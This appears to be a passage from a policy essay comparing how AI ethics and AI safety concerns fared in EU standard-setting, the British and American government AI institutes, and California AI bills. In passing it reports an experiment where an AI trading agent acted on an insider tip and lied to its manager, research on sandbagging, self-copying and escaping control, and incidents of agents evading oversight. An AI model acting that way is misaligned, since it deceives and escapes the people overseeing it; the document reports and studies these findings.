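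Money explains much of the imbalance. Participants usually have to pay membership fees to a national standards body and give up a lot of working time. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, and so place employees in several delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries made much the same point in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Large companies can also offer their internal policies as a first draft, which gives them an early say in what the standard covers. If the 13 people from civil society split evenly among the committee's five working groups, each group would have fewer than three of them.

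The European Commission (2025) named five examples of civil society participants: ANEC, which represents consumers; the trade union confederation ETUC; the children's rights group 5Rights; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit. All five work mainly on present harms, but the Commission didn't present the list as complete. The count sorts people by employer, so some of those from think tanks or consultancies may belong to the safety camp. Nor can we tell from the count whether the two camps worked together on the committee. It does suggest that each would be heavily outnumbered, which is a reason for them to cooperate without agreeing on priorities.

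Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wants the European Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission had already told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission does require CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they help small companies and societal groups take part.

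### Can a technical standard protect a right?

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had never used such standards to certify respect for fundamental rights before the AI Act. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as the chemicals in toys. A committee can set a limit for a chemical, a laboratory can measure the amount, and scientists know something about how the dose relates to the harm. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC asked how anyone could translate human rights into technical terms.

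Part of the translation seems feasible. For hiring software, a standard could specify how many test applications to use, which groups to compare and how to report uncertainty. Setting the limit is much harder. The act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable". If the committee allowed a gap of five percentage points between groups, it would be deciding how much unequal treatment the law tolerates, a question that usually belongs to legislators and judges. If it set no limit, a company could follow every step in the standard and still sell software with a gap of eight points.

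Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" while the harm remained. Even the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that process standards tend to make outcomes harder to enforce.

The European Commission responds that its officials check every standard against the act before it has legal effect, and that it stressed the need for expertise in fundamental rights in its request to CEN and CENELEC. But it also calls standardisation a private activity and says it can't interfere with technical content that meets the law's requirements. A limit on bias is hard to classify as either technical content or a legal requirement, because it looks technical but settles a legal question.

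The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked during the negotiations over the act whether it would be better not to rely on European standards. Dropping the standards would solve the problem of who decides. But the critics are less convincing about measurement than about limits, because companies would still need some way to measure bias, and outsiders would struggle to compare their results without a common method.

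Safety advocates could make the same complaint. A standard might require a company to judge catastrophic risks by a careful procedure, and the company could follow it, call the risk acceptable and release the model. Anyone who cares about outcomes, whichever outcome they fear most, has reason to distrust a standard that certifies only the procedure.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules should have applied from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now these:

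| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement against providers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

In the introduction to the regulation, the legislators give two main reasons for the delay. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies could still have complied, because a standard is the easiest way to follow the act but not the only one. The legislators' argument was about cost, since without the standards companies would have had to work out for themselves what the requirements meant. The delay gave companies that sell high-risk systems more time, and companies had the most people on the committee, but that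 doesn't show that they slowed the work on purpose.

An earlier proposal would have tied the start of the rules to the standards being ready, with a final deadline. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. Further delays in the committee therefore can't postpone the rules again unless legislators pass another law.

The National Law Review confirms that the duties on the most capable models, including those on systemic risk, stayed on schedule. The AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, although the European Commission says it still prefers to start with technical discussions with companies. The result is lopsided, because rules on weapons and loss of control have been enforceable since August 2026, while job applicants must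 wait at least another 16 months for the rules on hiring software.

The legislators didn't necessarily rank the harms that way. The duties on general-purpose models rest on a code that independent experts finished in about a year, whereas the high-risk rules depended on a committee that works by consensus. The camps' concerns also overlap. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons and loss of control among the large-scale harms that model providers must address.

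The Omnibus also contains measures that the ethics camp has reason to welcome. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions, but doesn't require them to check for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a company's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

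The delay may be permanent for some products. Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the requirements on bias. If the software is intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

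## Running government AI institutes

A minister can redirect a government AI institute with a single speech, whereas a European standard changes slowly because many national bodies have to agree on it. These institutes employ researchers to test advanced AI models, often before a company releases them. Britain and the United States each set one up in November 2023, and in 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name. The British government also announced that its institute would not focus on bias, which had been part of its job.

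### How an institute works

An institute starts with a mandate from the government, which sets its tasks and the harms it should address. In the policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked the new institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, do research on making them safer, and share what it learned. The four priorities for evaluation were whether a system could help attackers, how it could affect society, how strong its safeguards were, and whether people could lose control of it. Effects on society included biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". The paper also said the institute would not be a regulator or decide whether a company could release a model.

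The researchers the institute then hires partly determine which harms it can test for. In February 2024 it had about two dozen, too few to evaluate every model. It began with risks that were significant and plausible and for which it or a partner had expertise (AI Safety Institute, 2024). *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced two research directors. Geoffrey Irving, a typical recruit from the safety camp, had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, led the work on society. Without someone in Summerfield's post, bias could have stayed in the mandate without anyone testing for it.

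The institute relies on companies' promises to give it access to their models because, unlike the EU's AI Office, it has no legal power to demand it. Its staff choose which models to test, partly by how much computing power went into training them and how many people will be able to use them. They may run automated sets of questions, ask experts to try to get past a model's safeguards, or compare people who use the model with people who use a search engine. The institute then gives the company feedback and publishes some of the results. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests.

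| Step | What staff can decide | What others decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | How to divide their effort within it | Ministers write it and can replace it |
| Hiring | Which researchers to recruit | Ministers control the budget and can intervene in senior appointments |
| Access | Which models to ask for | Companies agree or refuse |
| Testing | Questions, methods and experts | Ministers can order work on a particular threat |
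| Publication | Which findings are sound enough to release | Governments can hold results back, and companies' secrets stay out |

Staff have the most freedom over testing and the least over the mandate. Suppose the tenants' union had asked the British institute in early 2024 to check whether a language model treated people differently based on class. Summerfield's team could have agreed without asking a minister, because the mandate covered the question. A year later, the same request would have fallen outside the institute's declared focus.

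### Britain's agenda before and after

The institute had already run a test of that kind and presented it at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, playing the part of a friend, recommend a career to each one. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. For a teenager with the same interests but less affluent parents, it suggested diplomat 13 per cent of the time and historian 74 per cent. The researchers chose career advice because it could affect what a person earns.

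At the same summit, the institute showed an experiment by Apollo Research, a non-profit in the safety camp. An AI agent managing a simulated share portfolio received an illegal insider tip, acted on it 70 per cent of the time, and often lied about it when its manager asked. So one small organisation was presenting both camps' concerns to the same politicians. But it treated misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems as separate areas of work, so its staff could share an office without agreeing on which harms to prioritise.

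Bias was becoming less prominent well before the institute changed its name. In early 2024 it said it would build on the career test, but focus particularly on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the tests it ran on publicly available models that April covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems.

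Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, in Munich on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but also quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on".

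That is about half right. Weapons and cyberattacks were priorities from the beginning, and the published tests had concentrated on them for almost a year. But the founding paper had listed discrimination as something to evaluate, and the institute had designed its own test for it. The paper also put "AI security" in the mandate alongside safety, but defined it only as protecting AI systems from attack. In 2025 the government broadened the term to cover most of what the institute had been doing under the old name, apart from its work on bias.

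The clearest record of the new priorities is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which appeared in May 2025. It can be set against the documents of 2023 and 2024:

| Harm | 2023–24 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Priority | Priority |
| Crime, such as fraud and child abuse images | Cybercrime only | Separate area, with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | Priority | Priority, in much more detail |
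| Manipulation and psychological harm | Part of "societal impacts" | Separate area, "human influence" |
| Disruption of institutions and the economy | Mainly effects on democracy and trust | Separate area, "societal resilience" |
| Bias and discrimination | Named as a subject for testing | Not among the six risk areas |

The institute's work on loss of control is very close to the safety camp's interests. The institute had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without help. It planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test, and whether models try to escape human control. This work counts as security under the new agenda because the agenda prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security.

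Some present harms also stayed on the agenda. The AI Security Institute's page about its societal resilience team mentions chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that undermine learning in schools. The agenda includes research into emotional bonds with chatbots and a study that could show whether AI deceives some groups of people more easily than others, which is a question about unequal harm. So the government removed the subject most closely tied to civil rights rather than replacing all present harms with future ones.

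### Where bias went

On the day of his statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) also wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He told her that the government was still working on bias, but that his department was doing so elsewhere. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported people developing ways to reduce discrimination, and the department's work on "AI assurance" was meant to ensure that organisations across the economy adopted AI responsibly.

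This division of labour is reasonable in principle, and it resembles the EU code drafters' argument for leaving discrimination to other laws. But the institute had a standing team of researchers who test models, and early access to the models, which the other programmes lacked, at least as Kyle described them. If bias comes from the underlying model, as it may in the tenant-scoring example, a grant to the maker of the scoring software won't necessarily address it.

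Organisations in the ethics camp objected to different parts of the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research organisation that is critical of the technology industry, was more worried about the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It argued that the most advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities and so could threaten national security if the armed forces used them. AI Now was making a security argument, but it evidently did not want the security agencies to set the agenda.

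### The American centre

In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It would also look for foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems.

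Those examples include neither discrimination nor loss of control. The word "demonstrable" might explain why loss of control is missing, since in 2025 there was little evidence of AI systems escaping control outside experiments, but it can't explain the absence of discrimination, which researchers can demonstrate fairly easily, as the British career test showed. The examples were not a complete list, however, and the government didn't rule out work on bias as explicitly as Britain had. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

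Lutnick justified the change by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he also promised that CAISI would ensure AI systems met national security standards. Since nobody had settled what national security required, the centre's work depended heavily on who ran it and who gave them orders.

The US centre's director and name both changed repeatedly in 2026. Elizabeth Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the government appointed a former Anthropic researcher named Burns as director in April and reversed the decision within days. The next director resigned after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since been acting director as well.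 The centre's consortium of outside organisations got a new name in May, and by November the centre itself had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Its access to models improved the same year. In May 2026 it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. A change of mandate can therefore change the terms on which staff get access to a model.

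In August the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that taking part is voluntary. The centre therefore gained more models to test but no power to compel a company to hand one over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that even the centre's existing responsibilities are not written into law, so a president can change them without asking Congress.

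Meanwhile the public saw less of the centre's work. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources. Members of Congress asked about the pause in August, but the centre still wasn't publishing in November. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House hadn't released the August testing framework either.

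Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this will lead the centre to soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

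### Which harms count as security

Most of the harms that both countries' institutes still cover involve an attacker, such as someone who steals data or releases a pathogen. Governments already have police, soldiers and spies whose job is to stop such people. Fraud and child abuse images fit the same pattern, which may be why the British institute could add them so easily.

Discrimination fits badly with the idea of security as protecting citizens from enemies. A landlord who rejects Black applicants because of a faulty score may not know that the software is biased, and the company that made it may not know either. Sometimes the harm comes from a government department that uses AI to decide who gets benefits. A ministry that thinks of security this way is unlikely to count itself among the threats.

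Loss of control has no human attacker, but the British government included it by treating the model as the source of the threat. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Incidents over the summer then made this easier to argue. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI described AI agents doing things that their operators never intended (Narayan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of these incidents, and the institute had reported one of its own.

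In October the government said it would consider using a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Both camps support incident reporting, but this version would mainly serve the safety camp because the plans concern cyber risks, essential services and autonomous agents. They would not cover a case such as biased software rejecting a tenant.

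### Whether the safety camp won

On one reading of these changes, the safety camp's agenda survived and the ethics camp's did not. The British evidence supports this fairly well. The institute still lists alignment (how reliably AI systems do what people intend) and control (how to oversee those that don't) among its research areas. It has also promoted people who do this work. In September 2026 Jade Leung, formerly its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce.

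Some American advocates read their own government's decision in a similar way. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". A group that wants the centre to keep its funding has good reason to say this publicly, even if its staff privately disagree.

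On the other reading, a security agenda that neither camp chose displaced both. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece at Harvard, argued that the renaming of the American institute marked a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. That would be a loss for both camps, since the safety camp cares most about long-term risk and the ethics camp about public accountability. According to an article on the AI Now Institute's website, the secret testing framework, judging by leaks, doesn't address many core concerns about AI safety.

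This second reading fits the United States better. The safety camp has kept tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, a substantial part of what it wanted. But the government's list of examples left out loss of control, and the August framework concentrates on hacking. The halt to publishing results hurts both camps, because a biosecurity charity can't check whether a model's safeguards work and a civil rights lawyer can't find out whether anyone tested for bias.

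Even in Britain, the safety camp's success may depend on its interests coinciding with the government's. Ministers kept the subjects they could describe as threats to the country, which included much of the safety camp's agenda. The camp would have a better claim to have won if the institute had kept a subject that mattered to safety researchers but embarrassed the government or the security services. Its published agenda includes no such subject. In October the minister for AI told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but this was an appeal, and the institute still had no power to stop a release.

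When cuts threatened the American institute in February 2025, the two camps defended it together, at least in public, although both readings can make it sound as though they were fighting each other for control of the institutes. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which later fought to keep discrimination covered in the EU code, said that closing the institute would undermine efforts to make AI "safe and effective" (Fortune, 2025). Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a safety camp organisation, warned that the government would lose its ability to research critical safety concerns.

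This is good evidence that the two camps can support the same institution. It doesn't show which harms they wanted the institution to study first, and the government didn't leave that choice to them. If ministers had let the camps negotiate a mandate, the result might have shown whether years of policy work had brought their priorities closer.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the same 2023 summit, is further from ministers' control. It reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned it and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair, but DSIT's founding paper gave the writing to academics, advised by a panel representing the countries at the summit, and ruled out policy recommendations. A minister could not easily have a chapter added or removed, though the report isn't wholly separate from the government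 because its secretariat is in the British institute.

The report at first covered both camps' concerns. When the interim edition appeared in 2024, the UK government published a comment by Marietje Schaake, who would soon help lead the drafting of the EU code. Schaake named bias among the present harms that leaders should reduce while preparing for more powerful AI. The first full edition, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, as well as on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A few weeks later, Kyle cited this edition in a letter as a reason to study risks from the models themselves, without mentioning that it also treated bias as a risk.

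The second edition, in February 2026, dropped its separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It still covered the main dangers from misuse and loss of control, as well as AI's effects on jobs, and it added a section on human autonomy, which includes people's growing reliance on AI. The stated reason was a focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report acknowledged wider concerns such as fairness and privacy, and was meant to complement other assessments of them, including those of a new United Nations scientific panel.

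This narrowing of scope makes it harder to blame politicians alone for the loss of bias as a topic. The British institute gives weight to risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and the international report now focuses on frontier AI. Discrimination ranks low under both rules, as it did under the EU code's test. Someone could apply any of these rules in good faith and leave discrimination out, even if they thought it was the more serious problem.

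Still, the people who write such a rule choose what it measures. A report about the AI harms that already affect the most people would probably have put discrimination near the front and left the escape of a future model to others. The UN panel can review the research on bias that the international report now leaves out. But the panel doesn't test unreleased models, so it can't take over the kind of experiment the British institute ran on teenagers' careers.

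## Which groups back which state AI bills

California's legislature records which outside groups support or oppose a bill, whereas ministers rarely record which groups they listened to when deciding what a government institute studies. Any organisation can send a legislative committee a letter for or against a bill, and the committee's staff list its name at the end of their analysis. Between 2024 and 2026 the legislature considered bills on AI catastrophes and bills on unfair decisions by software, so anyone can check which groups backed which bills.

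In Sacramento a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it. These are the six bills that matter most here:

| Bill | Main content | Sponsors | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocols, a shutdown capability and audits for the most expensive models | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Vetoed |
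| AB 2930 (2024) | Impact assessments and notices for tools that make important decisions about people | None | Died in the Senate |
| SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Encode Justice, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Law |
| SB 7 (2025) | Human review when software disciplines or fires workers | California Federation of Labor Unions | Vetoed |
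| AB 1018 (2025–26) | Bias testing, notices and appeals for automated decisions | SEIU California, TechEquity Action | Died in the Senate |
| SB 947 (2026) | New version of SB 7 | California Federation of Labor Unions | Law |

### Catastrophe and discrimination in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes an early version, which required developers to decide before training a model whether they could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. Developers that couldn't rule them out had to secure the model and be able to shut it down completely. They could not train or release the model if an unreasonable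 risk remained.

The bill had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI. The third, Economic Security California Action, works mainly on economic inequality. Several technology companies and labour organisations supported the bill, while a coalition of industry associations opposed it.

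Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 would have regulated software with a controlling role in decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, education and health care, whatever the size of the underlying model. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), the bill would have required developers and users of these tools to assess their impact, and given people the right to know about a tool, to opt out and to get an explanation. No outside group sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024). It died without a vote on the Senate floor, a year after a very similar bill died in the Assembly.

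SB 1047 passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His message appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the official analysis of SB 53. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost, regardless of whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" or makes critical decisions. Bauer-Kahan had taken almost exactly this use-based approach in AB 2930. A year later Newsom also vetoed SB 7, which regulated AI by its use, so it would be a mistake to read his veto of SB 1047 as a win for the ethics camp.

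### Unions, actors and women's groups

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. None of these groups belongs to the safety camp. If they had come to see catastrophe as the most important danger from AI, that would be good evidence for the strong claim.

The unions' support has a simpler explanation in the text of the bill. SB 1047 would have started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give universities and others an alternative to the big technology companies. Even the early version called for a study of whether CalCompute could help keep technologists in public jobs. The bill also included protections for employees who reported violations. A union could want these provisions even if it thought an engineered pandemic was very unlikely.

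Wiener's next bill, SB 53, made CalCompute's appeal to labour more explicit. It gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the group that plans CalCompute, and requires the group to consider how the cluster could give priority to existing public employees. Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both bills, also had reason to want a public alternative to private computing power.

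This doesn't explain the actors' or the women's groups' support as well. SAG-AFTRA was already fighting companies over digital copies of performers, and Newsom signed two bills on the subject the same month he vetoed SB 1047. The union may simply have wanted the state to be tougher on AI companies. In that case, it would have shared an opponent with the bill's other backers without necessarily agreeing with them about which harms matter most.

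Alternatively, the groups may have traded support. In that case one would expect safety organisations to back a bill that the unions cared about, such as AB 1018, which SEIU California, the state council of a large service workers' union, co-sponsored in 2025. At least 13 organisations that clearly belong to the safety camp registered in support of SB 53, including the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Policy, but none of the 13 registered in support of AB 1018. They may have returned the favour less publicly, for example by agreeing to the seats on the CalCompute group.

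The list of SB 53's supporters is also a rough test of whether SB 1047's allies had changed their priorities. The California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a council of ironworkers registered support, but SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her did not. The National Organization for Women's California branch registered support for AB 1018 instead. This is weak evidence, because SB 53 was less controversial and needed fewer prominent supporters, but the absent groups' support for SB 1047 looks more like help with one campaign than a lasting change of agenda.

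### How SB 53 became easier to support

After his veto, Newsom asked a group led by three academics and policy experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend a better approach. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener used some of its recommendations in SB 53, which asked much less of companies than SB 1047 had:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
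|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk |
| Outside auditor | Required | Say whether outsiders took part in assessments |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing power, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing power to train, the maximum fine for a first offence fell from $10 million to $1 million. The fullest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the new maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue.

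Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter, the company praised the disclosure requirements, contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill, and said SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic and several other developers already did. The Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final bill in September 2025.

The safety camp got a good part of what it wanted. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who assess these risks can report dangers without retaliation. Large developers must also send summaries to the state describing the risks from models they use only internally.

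But SB 53 offers very little to a tenants' union. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The tenant-scoring software in the audit example causes 4,000 extra refusals a year, spread over thousands of separate decisions, and no deaths. It would not count even if it caused 4 million refusals. SB 53 leaves out discrimination entirely, while the EU code at least requires companies to consider it before they can set it aside.

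### The fight over automated decisions

Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018, which covered software that makes or helps make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing, insurance, and pretrial release. Developers would have had to test the software for accuracy and unequal effects on different groups. Anyone facing such a decision would have received notice and been able to correct wrong information and appeal.

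This time the bill had sponsors: SEIU California and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on how technology affects workers and tenants. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025), they based their argument on harm that had already happened, such as lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. In EPIC's *AB 1018 Letter of Support* (2025), the coalition wrote that such systems had existed in Californian communities long before large language models.

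Many organizations, including some public bodies, opposed the bill. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that it covered businesses of every size in every industry, including low-risk uses of software. Hospitals, banks, insurers and employers' groups also opposed it. The Judicial Council of California said in its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) that it shared the aim of keeping people responsible for decisions, but asked senators to vote no unless the bill exempted the courts. The Senate's fiscal staff estimated that complying could cost state agencies, which also use the kind of software the bill covered, hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

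Bauer-Kahan made large concessions. Amendments in July removed the bill's right to opt out of automated decisions, and amendments in September removed its coverage of generative AI. She then put the bill on hold until 2026. She called this a pause to get the bill right, "not a retreat", in her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). LAist reported that the pause would leave more time for talks with Newsom and the bill's opponents.

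### Counting the names

Staff compiled the official analyses within a few days of each other in September 2025, so they are directly comparable. The analysis of SB 53 has 56 lines of supporters, but three are versions of Encode's name, which leaves 54 organisations. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025) lists 57 supporters of AB 1018.

Six organisations appear on both lists:

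- SEIU California
- California Federation of Labor Unions
- TechEquity Action
- Economic Security California Action
- Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology
- Oakland Privacy, a local group of volunteers

The two bills had 105 different supporters (54 + 57 − 6), of which six, or about 6 per cent, supported both. "Tech Oversight California" is on one list and "Tech Oversight Project" is on the other. If they are the same group, the overlap is seven organisations out of 104, or about 7 per cent. Either way, roughly one in nine supporters of SB 53 also registered support for AB 1018.

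None of the six groups that support both bills is devoted to catastrophic risk, and none is a traditional civil rights group. Two are union bodies that lobby on hundreds of subjects, and the others have broad interests in technology, privacy or the economy. The local Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, Equal Rights Advocates and the Greenlining Institute appear only on the list for AB 1018, the discrimination bill. The Center for AI and Digital Policy registered support for the catastrophe bill but not for AB 1018, although it had criticised the EU code for demoting discrimination.

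The two camps' bills had mostly different supporters, but their opponents overlapped far more. Nine organisations opposed SB 53, either outright or unless it was amended, and eight of them also opposed AB 1018, including CalChamber, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet.

The University of California supported SB 53, which would place CalCompute within the university if possible, but opposed AB 1018, which its health system expected to cost $42 million at first and $24 million a year afterwards. These positions probably reflect the university's budget more than how its staff rank the dangers of AI, and other supporters and opponents of the bills may have equally practical reasons.

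The count has serious limits, because a small group can't study every bill and may not oppose the ones it says nothing about. Alajaji (2026) writes in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a much larger digital rights group, monitored nearly 100 Californian bills over two years. An organisation with one policy officer might have time for three or four.

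The lists also treat every organisation alike, so a union federation counts the same as a university research lab. And they go out of date. AB 1018 had the same 57 supporters in September as in July, although the bill was much weaker by then. According to the analysis of SB 53, some groups may not have had time to reconsider their positions after amendments that were less than a week old.

### Losing the same tool twice

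Both bills included independent audits in the summer of 2025. Starting in 2030, SB 53 would have required audits to check that developers were complying with the law. AB 1018 would have required developers to hire an auditor to check their compliance. It would originally have required the same of some users of the software, such as an employer or landlord whose software affected more than 6,000 people in three years.

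CalChamber's coalition wanted companies to assess themselves instead. It argued that there were too few auditors, so existing ones could charge whatever they liked, and that nobody had set standards for their work. In July, Bauer-Kahan dropped the audits for users and delayed those for developers until 2030. In September, Wiener's audit requirement was removed from SB 53. The remaining audits in Bauer-Kahan's bill were removed the following August, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice from OCBC, a business council in Orange County. The council called the changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill.

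Both camps had asked the same legislature for audits, against nearly the same opponents, and each lost separately. This supports the weak claim about tools, but it also shows how little agreement on a tool can achieve when each camp campaigns alone. A joint campaign might not have saved the audits, but it would have let Wiener and Bauer-Kahan call on 105 organisations instead of about 55 each.

Legislators were less divided than the groups. Wiener voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the Assembly committee that Bauer-Kahan chairs had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by ten votes to none. In June 2026, Bauer-Kahan and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, partnered on independent assessment (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*).

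Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. McNerney's SB 813 requires a state agency to approve and regulate "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of large AI models. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes this as the infrastructure for a voluntary system. Newsom signed both bills, which made California the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

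The auditor register is California's best example of policy work crossing the divide between AI ethics and AI safety, because two legislators known for bills on automated decisions built something that safety researchers can use. However, it doesn't require companies to hire an auditor. A tenants' union and a biosecurity charity could both find a registered auditor and still have no way to make a company accept an audit.

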